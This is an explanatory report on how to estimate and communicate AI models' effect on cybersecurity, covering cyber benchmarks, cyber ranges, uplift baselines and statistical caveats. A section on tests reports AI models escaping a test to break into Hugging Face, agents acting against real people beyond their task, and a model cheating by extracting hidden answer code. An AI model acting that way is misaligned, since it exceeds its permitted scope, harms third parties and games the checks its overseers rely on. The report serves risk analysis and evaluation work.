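# Estimating and communicating the uncertain impact of AI models on cybersecurity

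## What a model can do, what attackers do with it, and what harm follows

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write computer code, and the stronger ones can search it for security flaws. This helps companies repair flaws in their own code, but it also helps thieves find flaws to exploit. During 2025 and 2026, AI developers, governments and security firms have had to estimate how much particular models would change attacks on computer systems, sometimes before anyone outside the developer had used the model. They have then had to tell the public what they knew and how sure they were.

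The best-known case began on 7 April 2026, when the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic gave it only to selected companies. Six weeks later, Vicens reported for Reuters in *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated* that some security practitioners thought the alarm was excessive. They doubted that Mythos would let criminals do much that they could not do already, though they did not deny that it was good at finding flaws.

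### Capability, uplift and impact

Public arguments about an AI model's effect on cybersecurity often confuse claims about capability, uplift and impact. Capability is what the model can do under stated test conditions, with given tools, budget and instructions. Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the best available alternative, which might be an older model, a free hacking tool or a hired expert. Impact is the change in real attacks and losses that the model causes. A good test can establish capability, but measuring uplift requires a comparison with the alternative, and measuring impact requires a count of real attacks and some reason to think the model changed that count.

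One researcher with early access to Mythos told Reuters that for months AI had been finding more bugs than people knew what to do with. This casts doubt on Mythos's uplift (how much it adds to what people could already do), though not on its capability. But the researcher also said that Mythos found more with a weaker prompt (the instruction a user types), whereas older models had needed long and complicated ones. Mythos might therefore help experts only a little and beginners more, and a single figure for its uplift would hide that difference.

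Uplift may not lead to impact. Attackers with a better tool may have no reason to attack more often. Defenders may also run the same model first and fix the flaws it finds, so a model that helps every attacker who uses it could still reduce the number of break-ins. Harm can also rise considerably without any impressive new capability, if AI makes existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible. CSIS argues that this is mostly what AI has done so far.

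The definition of impact requires causation, which is hard to establish. Reported break-ins may rise in the months after a model's release because of that model, another model, a war, or better detection by firms.

### Flaws, exploits and the public catalogue

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do something its owner did not permit. An exploit is a working method of doing so. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be a long process, and Britské listy's *Co je Mythos AI a proč by mohl představovat hrozbu* (2026), a Czech explainer, rightly separates pointing out a flaw from abusing it. Many flaws are shielded by other protections, or crash a program without giving an intruder anything, and nobody ever builds an exploit for them.

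A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has no fix for yet, usually because the maker does not know about it. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, which lists flaws whether or not attackers have used them.

A case from October 2026 shows why capability, attacks and harm need separate measures. PHP is the programming language behind about 70 per cent of the websites whose server-side language is known. *AISN #84*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that several security researchers, all using AI, had developed an exploit against it over some months. The maintainers announced on 20 October that an emergency update for two flaws was coming, and they released the fixes the next day. Until then the flaws were zero-days, even though the maintainers knew about them, and *The Hackening* (thezvi,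 2026) cites an Amazon report that attackers were already exploiting PHP on 17 October. After the announcement, the network company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to use the flaws. One cannot tell from the number of flaws or the number of attempts how many attempts succeeded or how much they harmed the victims.

The newsletter also reports a finding by the Google Threat Intelligence Group that AI has doubled the monthly rate of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026. The same caution applies, because a doubling in disclosures does not mean that attacks doubled too.

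### An ordinary intrusion

Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a medium-sized manufacturer. It first looks for a target by scanning the internet for companies with exposed or outdated systems, and reading about who works there and how much the company could afford to pay. Language models help with the reading. CSIS reports that attackers now start scanning for a newly disclosed flaw within minutes of the CVE announcement.

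The group then has to get in, and exploiting a software flaw is one of several ways to do so. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). Attackers exploited applications that face the public internet, tricked staff with fraudulent messages (phishing), misused valid accounts, or exploited remote services. An attacker who already has a working password does not need a zero-day to get in. CSIS reports that 82 per cent of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malicious software.

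Once inside, the group typically holds one machine or one employee's account, which is worth little by itself. It still has to learn how the systems connect, obtain an administrator's rights and reach the servers that hold designs, payroll or backups, all without setting off an alarm. If the firm has divided its network into separate segments, the intruders may get no further and gain nothing from the flaw that let them in.

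The last step is the theft or extortion. The group copies the files, perhaps encrypts the originals so that the company cannot work, and demands payment. This also takes labour. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) describes an American firm that gave in to a gang's demands in October and tried to pay, but the criminals replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity.

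Security professionals divide attacks into finer steps. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, has 14 "tactics", from reconnaissance to the final damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds risk models on this catalogue and assumes that an attacker must succeed at every tactic the attack requires, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each tactic. As an invented example, if the group gets in on 30 per cent of its attempts, goes on to reach the valuable servers half the time, and completes the extortion in 80 per cent of the cases where it gets that far, it succeeds in 12 per cent of all attempts. A model that doubled its chance of getting in would raise this to 24 per cent. Even a model that made entry certain would raise it to only 40 per cent, because the later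 steps would be as hard as before.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is crude. A real attacker can partly succeed at a step, and may find moving through a network easier the second time.

### Expected yearly harm

The chance of success is one of four quantities that together give the damage from a given kind of attack:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

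The attempts are counted over one year. "Expected" means an average over many possible years, so any one year may be far quieter or far worse. Murray and colleagues use these four factors, as does their companion paper on method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

In an invented example, 200 groups each make 50 attempts a year, each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, and each success causes a loss of $500,000, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. If a model raises the chance of success to 3 per cent, the damage rises to $150 million. If it instead raises each of the four factors by a fifth, a change that might escape notice in any one of them, the damage roughly doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). In the estimates of Murray and colleagues, no single factor accounts for most of the increase. They distinguish efficacy uplift (attacks succeed more often), volume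 uplift (attackers launch more of them) and target uplift (attackers reach larger, more valuable and better defended victims).

The impact of a model is the yearly harm in a world that has it, minus the yearly harm in the same world without it. This difference depends heavily on which world is chosen as the baseline. Murray and colleagues use a baseline in which attackers get negligible help from AI, which is sensible for measuring what AI as a whole adds. Someone deciding about one new model needs a baseline that already includes the older models, and the difference will usually be smaller.

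A laboratory test mainly helps estimate an attack's chance of success, and only for the technical steps the testers included. If they also record time and cost, the test gives some indication of how many attempts an attacker could make. The Center for AI Safety reports that researchers at the security firm Claroty used AI to develop exploits against a supermarket refrigeration system in 28 minutes for about $6. At that price, an attacker can afford to fail often. Florian Tramèr, a professor of cyber security at ETH Zurich, similarly says in The Week's *AI arms race* that a lone hacker can try thousands of variants and, if one attack fails, move on to the next.

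Capability assessments cannot show how many people want to attack, whether they can get the model, how much the fear of arrest deters them, or what a hospital loses when its systems are down for a week. That evidence has to come from intelligence about attackers, police work, incident counts and insurers. This is why Murray and colleagues call capability assessments "an imperfect proxy" for risk.

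The identity also explains how two statements from the NCSC in November 2026 can both be true. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) summarises the NCSC's annual review, which found that none of the AI use it had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, marked the review's publication with a warning of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". The number of incidents can rise without any new method, because when old methods become easier to use, more people use them and each person uses them more often.

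### Novices, criminal groups and states

How much a model helps depends on what the attacker lacks. The Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024) breaks this down by phase of attack and type of attacker. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For most purposes, it is enough to divide attackers roughly into novices, criminal groups and states.

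A model that gives novices the knowledge they lack can quickly increase the number of attackers. CSIS was sceptical of this in spring 2026 because AI-generated attack code often contains serious errors that unskilled users cannot recognise. States' best operators are already skilled, and CSIS finds that Russian and Chinese espionage groups have used AI to refine their existing abilities. One Russian group built a language model into its malware, but the security firm CrowdStrike saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness from it.

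CrowdStrike considers moderately resourced attackers "highly likely to benefit the most" from AI models, a view CSIS adopts. Its examples are North Korea and Akira, a criminal group that has hit more than 250 organisations. The category is based on resources, so it can include states as well as criminal groups. Such attackers know enough to check and use what a model produces, but have lacked the people to work at the speed and scale of the best attackers. A model mainly increases the number of attacks they can attempt, and perhaps the size of the victims they can take on.

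The argument is plausible, but the models of Murray and colleagues suggest no uniform pattern in who gains. Those models rest on expert estimates about the AI of 2025, and CrowdStrike's argument rests on its judgement as a firm that investigates intrusions, so neither is a measurement. The case that novices gain less also depends on a human having to catch the model's mistakes, and an AI agent that runs its own code, detects failures and tries again does part of that checking itself. By November 2026, *What happened in Black October?* (Wilson, 2026) had relayed the commentator Noah Smith's claim that a criminal no longer needs to know how to code. Smith attributed much of this to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the developer can neither withdraw them nor enforce their safeguards. His claim is commentary, not data, but it is reason enough to treat the CSIS ranking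 as a judgement about early 2026 that needs checking again.

Which attackers matter most also depends on what one is trying to protect. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75 per cent of them were linked to states. A model that helped only novices would barely change the number of state-linked incidents, but it might still ruin many small firms.

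### Chronology, April to October 2026

- On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, warned of what it could do in the wrong hands, and limited access to selected companies under a programme called Project Glasswing.
- On 20 May Reuters reported that the early fears were looking overstated, with practitioners arguing that the harder problem was to validate and repair the flaws that AI finds.
- In late July, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, Nvidia launched an alliance to defend open models and Anthropic's chief executive disputed that open access necessarily favours defenders, while, as Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) notes, the supply of open models kept growing.
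- In October most of the security, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed saw a sharp rise in break-ins, which experts attributed largely to AI agents, though The Business Times also names firms whose counts stayed flat.

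## Testing what a model can do

Before releasing a model, a developer or a government laboratory can measure how often the model succeeds at the technical steps of an attack. Testers use short puzzles, exercises in building exploits, simulated networks, and searches for unknown flaws in real software, listed here roughly from least to most realistic. Puzzles are easy to repeat, but a good simulated network takes months to build, and a single attempt on it can last two days. Results from more realistic tests therefore tend to be based on fewer attempts.

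### Short puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the tester hides a string of characters (the flag) behind a security flaw, and the model solves the puzzle by retrieving it. The score is the share of puzzles the model solves. Cybench is a set of 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions. The best score on it rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a security firm whose tests several AI developers use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has puzzles at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete any of the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of its attempts at them.

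Scores also depend on how many tries the tester allows. AISI reports the average success rate of a single try. For one of its own puzzle sets, OpenAI counts a puzzle as solved if any of 12 tries works, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a puzzle one time in ten would therefore score 10 per cent with a single try and 72 per cent with 12. The 12-try score is the relevant one if an attacker can retry easily and unnoticed, and the single-try score is the relevant one if the first failure alerts the victim.

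AISI also uses puzzle results to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human expert time) that it completes with a given reliability. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, were both well above that trend. It is hard to tell how far above, because only six of the puzzles take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. When a model solves nearly everything in a test, the test is "saturated" and can no longer be used to measure how good the model is.

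Solving a puzzle is easier than attacking a company because the model is told there is a flaw to find, has little else to search through, and needs only one skill at a time. Solutions to public puzzles may also be in the model's training data. Irregular keeps its own puzzles private for this reason, and the success rate on its hardest ones rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60 per cent by late autumn. Memory of published solutions cannot easily explain that rise, although Irregular attributes part of it to better tools around the models.

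### Building exploits for known flaws

Most cyber benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws rather than how well it finds them. ExploitBench, for example, consists of 41 real flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and tries to exploit it with the standard protections switched on. Scorers check how far the model gets through 16 ranked capabilities, and a perfect score means it can run code of its own choosing. That code still runs inside the browser's sandbox, which separates a web page from the rest of the computer, so a perfect score does not mean the model can take over the computer.

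ExploitGym is larger, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and ordinary programs. The standard protections are turned off. Scoring is all or nothing, and a language model judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Some of the flaws cannot give an attacker control. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 per cent can, so Epoch treats 65 per cent as the highest possible score.

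Scores reported for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, vary greatly with the choice of flaws. OpenAI claims a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, compares this with 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. Astra may have learned about the older flaws, and how others exploited them, from its training data. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, or some may be impossible to exploit. We cannot distinguish between these explanations from the two ExploitBench scores alone. If Epoch's ceiling applies to OpenAI's run, 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym is about two thirds of the highest score any model could achieve.

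These benchmarks quite closely resemble a common kind of attack, in which criminals read about a newly disclosed flaw and try to use it before companies install the fix. They are much less informative about zero-day attacks, in which the attacker has no description of the flaw to work from.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine the steps of an attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then received a later checkpoint of Mythos (a version saved later in its development), which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.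 GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the later one's 6 successes against the earlier one's 3 are weak evidence that it is better. A model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would succeed three or more times in ten about one time in 40, and a model with a true rate of 65 per cent would succeed three or fewer times about equally rarely. The 95% interval for a result of 3 out of 10 is therefore about 7 to 65 per cent, and for 6 out of 10 it is about 26 to 88 per cent. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37 for the difference, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to tell a true rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent with reasonable reliability.

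Other evidence suggests that the later checkpoint really was better. It finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never finished it. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial systems.

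In AISI's April test, the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and Mythos started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. So AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to their networks.

AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has some defences, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on individual machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The designers did not deliberately build in a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol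 in none. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

| Range | Model | Finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
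| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

A dozen runs are enough here because the outcome was so lopsided. The result also surprised AISI, which had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

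Zero Energy still differs from a real company in ways that help the attacker. No security team, human or AI, watched the alarms or responded to them. AISI had switched off a Windows protection for stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. A fault in the network's router also let the models reach internal systems directly. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's acknowledgement that the models in effect started from "a position of assumed compromise", though without any login details. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the models could get in from outside. AISI plans to test starting from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

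Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Both can be true because many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy. The test had no defenders, so it is too easy a stand-in for a bank with a round-the-clock security team, but perhaps not for a small manufacturer with nobody watching its network.

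Irregular's scenario tests include some of what AISI left out. *CyScenarioBench* describes simulated companies based on real incidents, with monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees the model can try to deceive. The model has to choose between several routes and recover from dead ends. Only a completed attack counts, and scores are much lower than on puzzles. According to Epoch, Mythos Preview scored 29.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6 per cent. Irregular concedes that no simulation fully reproduces the defenders and staff of a real organisation.

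Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on short individual tasks Astra scored 100 per cent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, it scored 52 per cent, against 51 per cent for Sol. The evasion results are especially relevant to Zero Energy. Evasion is the one skill that AISI's ranges barely test, so Astra's lead over Sol might be smaller on a network that somebody is monitoring.

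### Searching real software

The most realistic test is to give a model real software and see whether it finds a flaw that nobody knew about. AISI did something similar over two weeks, using several models to search a staging copy of its own research platform for misconfigurations. Its staff fixed several real problems as a result. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra found exploitable zero-days in browser and operating-system targets on its own.

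Finding a previously unknown flaw in real software is strong evidence of a model's skill, because the model cannot have memorised the flaw. The number of flaws found is much harder to interpret, because it also depends on which software the searchers chose, how much they spent and how thoroughly others had searched before. This is one reason the rise in CVEs during Project Glasswing does not by itself measure Mythos's ability.

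The curl project maintains a widely used code library for transferring data, one of the most heavily audited in the world, and had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. That seems right, but curl may also have had few flaws left. We can't infer from a poor result on curl what Mythos would find in software that nobody had searched carefully.

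Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tries to make such searches comparable. The targets are real phones, databases and other systems with their defences in place. Every model gets the same goal, starting position and budget, but is not told where to look. Irregular confirms success with a hidden value that the model can read only after reaching the goal. Irregular itself does not know the way in, so it estimates each challenge's difficulty beforehand and revises the estimate after seeing what the models do. It also gives partial credit. For example, it installed an app on one phone with a distinctive name that a browser has no legitimate way to learn. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past a security boundary.

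A test that uses real systems changes over time. Once someone publishes a flaw, finding it again no longer counts as a discovery, so Irregular warns against comparing a run in June with one in September.

Irregular concluded that Astra could consistently find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is consistent with AISI's findings on Zero Energy, which AISI called a hardened network, because the reports use "hardened" differently. AISI meant a well-configured company network with some protections missing, whereas FrontierCyber uses real products with their protections in place. Readers therefore have to check which defences were running in each test.

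### Epoch's index and the argument over GPT-5.5

With so many tests, people can pick the one that suits their argument. Epoch therefore combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. It adapted the method of its general capabilities index, which jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the published results. This allows comparisons between models that have taken only some of the same tests.

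Epoch then compared each new model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos reached its score about 7 months earlier than the trend predicted (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about 3 months earlier (1 to 5). The intervals overlap a little, so Mythos appears to be further ahead on the index, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

The index mainly measures exploit building. Much of Mythos's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and a benchmark of attacks on cryptocurrency contracts. The index also relies on judgement calls, such as the 65 per cent ceiling for ExploitGym, though Epoch found that any ceiling from 50 per cent upwards gave similar results. The figure of "7 months ahead" describes the pace of progress and does not translate into a number of extra break-ins.

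The index helps to settle an argument from spring 2026, when some people said the alarm over Mythos must have been exaggerated because GPT-5.5 was as good and had caused no catastrophe. They could cite AISI results, reported by gentic.news, in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on expert puzzles and Mythos scored 68.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3 of 10. The 2.8-point gap on the puzzles is smaller than the 4.4-point difference between this Mythos score and the 73 per cent AISI had reported for it in April, so the gap is a weak basis for ranking the models.

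Part of the explanation is that there were two versions of Mythos. The comparison used an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners was considerably stronger. Epoch calls this the "April" version, although the results AISI published in April came from the early checkpoint. AISI's result of 6 out of 10 came from the stronger version. People who called the models equal were roughly right about the early checkpoint, but companies were using the stronger version.

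Benchmark saturation hid the rest of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos. Suppose one model fails on one puzzle in 50 and another on one in 500. On a set of 40 puzzles, both will usually score close to 100 per cent, even though the first fails ten times as often. Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos were close to saturation. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out later, were hard enough to show a difference, and Mythos was clearly ahead on them. Both corrections show that the claim of equality was a poor argument against Mythos being dangerous, but neither shows that it was dangerous.

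### Errors in both directions

A model's test result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget the tester gives it, and poor elicitation can make the result too low. AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) so that it can compare models over the years, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. On its ranges it allowed 100 million, and Mythos was still improving when the budget ran out. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but AISI said that it might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). The consultancy Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing a model without the tools an attacker would attach to it materially understates the risk.

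Refusals also lower scores. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester using the public version of Astra might find it less capable than Sol. AISI ran all three models on Zero Energy with these safeguards off. This is the right way to measure capability, but it does not show what an ordinary user could get the models to do.

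Other features of a test make the result too high. The model's task is easier than an attacker's if protections are switched off, attack routes are planted, solutions have been published or nobody is defending the system. Models can also cheat. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. These were programming tasks, but a model that is good at finding security flaws is presumably also good at finding them in the test.

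These errors do not necessarily cancel out, because they affect different conclusions. Weak elicitation mainly casts doubt on failures, since a model that failed might have succeeded with a larger budget. A failure in a small-budget test is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Missing defences mainly cast doubt on successes, since a model that succeeded might have failed against a company that was monitoring for attacks. That is a reason to follow a success on an undefended range with a harder test before drawing conclusions about well-defended companies.

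### Models that attacked real targets during tests

In 2026, some models acted against real targets during tests, though no one intended them to. In the best-known case, the July break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI model found new vulnerabilities by itself, according to Booz Allen. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved, so the break-in did not require the strongest models described here. In another case, AISI gave AI agents internet access during a cyber test, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector.

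The Hugging Face case is important evidence that good test scores are not an artefact of artificial tests, because the model broke into a live company network that nobody had designed to be broken into. But we can't estimate a success rate from one break-in. We would also need to know how many other systems the models tried and failed to enter, and how well those systems were defended.

Criminals also may not be able to get the same result. Testers often run models with the safeguards off, and they pay for long runs with many attempts. A criminal who uses the public version has to get past refusals and monitoring, and one who uses an open-weight model has to use a weaker model, at least for some months. Mathur quotes AISI's point that a real attacker would also have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace any security team. The incidents are therefore better evidence of capability than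 of uplift or impact.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of runs. It ran Zero Energy without internet access. This is safer, but AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. Results from the closed environment may therefore understate what an attacker could do with the same model, and are harder to compare with results from tests in which models could go online.

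## Comparing the model with what attackers already have

Estimating uplift from a test result requires deciding what attackers would use without the new model. The plausible choices are no AI, existing security tools, the previous closed model (one available only through its developer), and the best open-weight model.

Comparing a new model with no AI measures what AI as a whole has added, so it overstates the effect of one more model. Existing security tools are a tougher standard because they now include ordinary AI models inside well-designed workflows. Techzine's *No Mythos, no problem* reports that the security company Hadrian says it used widely available models to find hundreds of flaws in open-source applications within hours. Hadrian's software splits the search into specific scenarios and has a separate agent check what the others find. The company has released that software under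 a free licence, so attackers can use it too.

A developer about to release a model mainly needs to know what will change on the day of release, so it should compare the model with its own previous model and its competitors' models. Someone asking whether withholding a model denies attackers any capability should compare it with the best open-weight model, which attackers already have.

The choice of comparison can change the size of the answer and even its sign. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, tested several models' cyber skills on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult puzzles. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench and 65.6 per cent on CTF-Archive. These scores and the others below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese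 company Z.ai released in June.

| Alternative to Mythos Preview | ExploitBench | Mythos's lead | CTF-Archive | Mythos's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7 | 16.5 | 70.5 | −4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1 | 19.1 | 48.4 | 17.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4 | 35.8 | 39.3 | 26.3 |

Someone deciding in July whether to release Mythos to everyone could truthfully have said that it was no better at puzzles than a model anyone could buy. (Mythos scored 4.9 points lower, but the standard error of the difference is about 3.9, so it may be chance.) They could also truthfully have said that Mythos scored more than two and a half times as high on exploit building as the best model anyone could download.

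The comparison also depends on the date. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, GLM-5.2 did not exist, and the next best model in AISI's tests was Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI judges GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, so the bottom row also roughly shows what Mythos added at the time.

These scores do not account for the safeguards on closed models, which matter a great deal to a criminal. CAISI tested those models with their outer safeguards switched off, and the public cannot get them in that form. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but none of ten exploit-building tasks, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its refusals. A weaker open model may therefore be more useful to an attacker whom a closed model's provider would refuse, monitor or ban.

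### Project Glasswing and the missing budget

Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to defenders, who used it on real software. Epoch AI counted the CVEs rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. Epoch expected the figures to grow, because a flaw enters the public catalogue some time after its discovery.

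The rise looks like strong evidence for Mythos until one asks what the searches cost. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders added more. A simple identity shows the problem:

flaws found = money spent on searching × flaws found per dollar

If the organisations spent 3.6 times as much on searching in May as in an average month of 2025, extra spending could explain the whole rise, with no change in flaws found per dollar. If they only doubled their spending, flaws found per dollar rose by a factor of 1.8. This figure usually falls as spending grows, because the easy flaws are found first, so if it stayed constant after a large increase in spending, that would be some evidence that the model helped. But without the spending figures, we cannot tell how much of the rise came from the model and how much from extra spending.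 Epoch concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos is at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

The partners' own accounts have a similar weakness. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks, but it was referring to OpenAI's models as well as Mythos.

To settle the matter, testers could choose several dozen programs before anyone has run the new model on them, freeze a copy of each, and spend the same amount running each model on each copy. Reviewers who did not know which model had written a report would confirm the flaws, merge duplicates and grade severity. The testers would repeat the test at several budgets, because the models' ranking may change with the budget. Hacktron, a company that sells AI security testing, reports that for most applications,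 running smaller models repeatedly can find more flaws for the money than running a larger one less often.

The budget should also include the time people spend checking reports. As an invented example, suppose a small model costs $10 a pass and has a 5 per cent chance of finding a given flaw, while a large one costs $100 a pass and has a 30 per cent chance. If $1,000 is spent on computing alone, the small model gets 100 passes and finds the flaw 99 per cent of the time, while the large one gets ten passes and finds it 97 per cent of the time. Now suppose that checking false alarms adds $150 per pass for the small model and $25 for the large one. The same $1,000 then buys six passes of the small model, which find the flaw 26 per cent of the time, or eight of the large one, which find it 94 per cent of the time. This matters for Mythos because Epoch thinks its advantage in discovery lies mostly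 in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

The software around the model also has to suit each model, or the test may favour whichever one the testers know best. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini had eight models look for 15 flaws that the maintainers of a small web application had already fixed. In Hacktron's own software, GPT-5.5 scored 89 per cent, weighted by severity, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 scored 69 per cent. In Codex, OpenAI's general coding tool, GPT-5.5 scored 49 per cent. That 40-point drop is twice GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek when both ran in Hacktron's software.

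Hacktron, which sells the software that performed well, ran this test on a single application. Pedhapati and colleagues published the result on a site that also advertises a partnership with OpenAI. Other companies' AI tools had already found the 15 flaws, so the test could not show whether any model finds flaws that such tools miss.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

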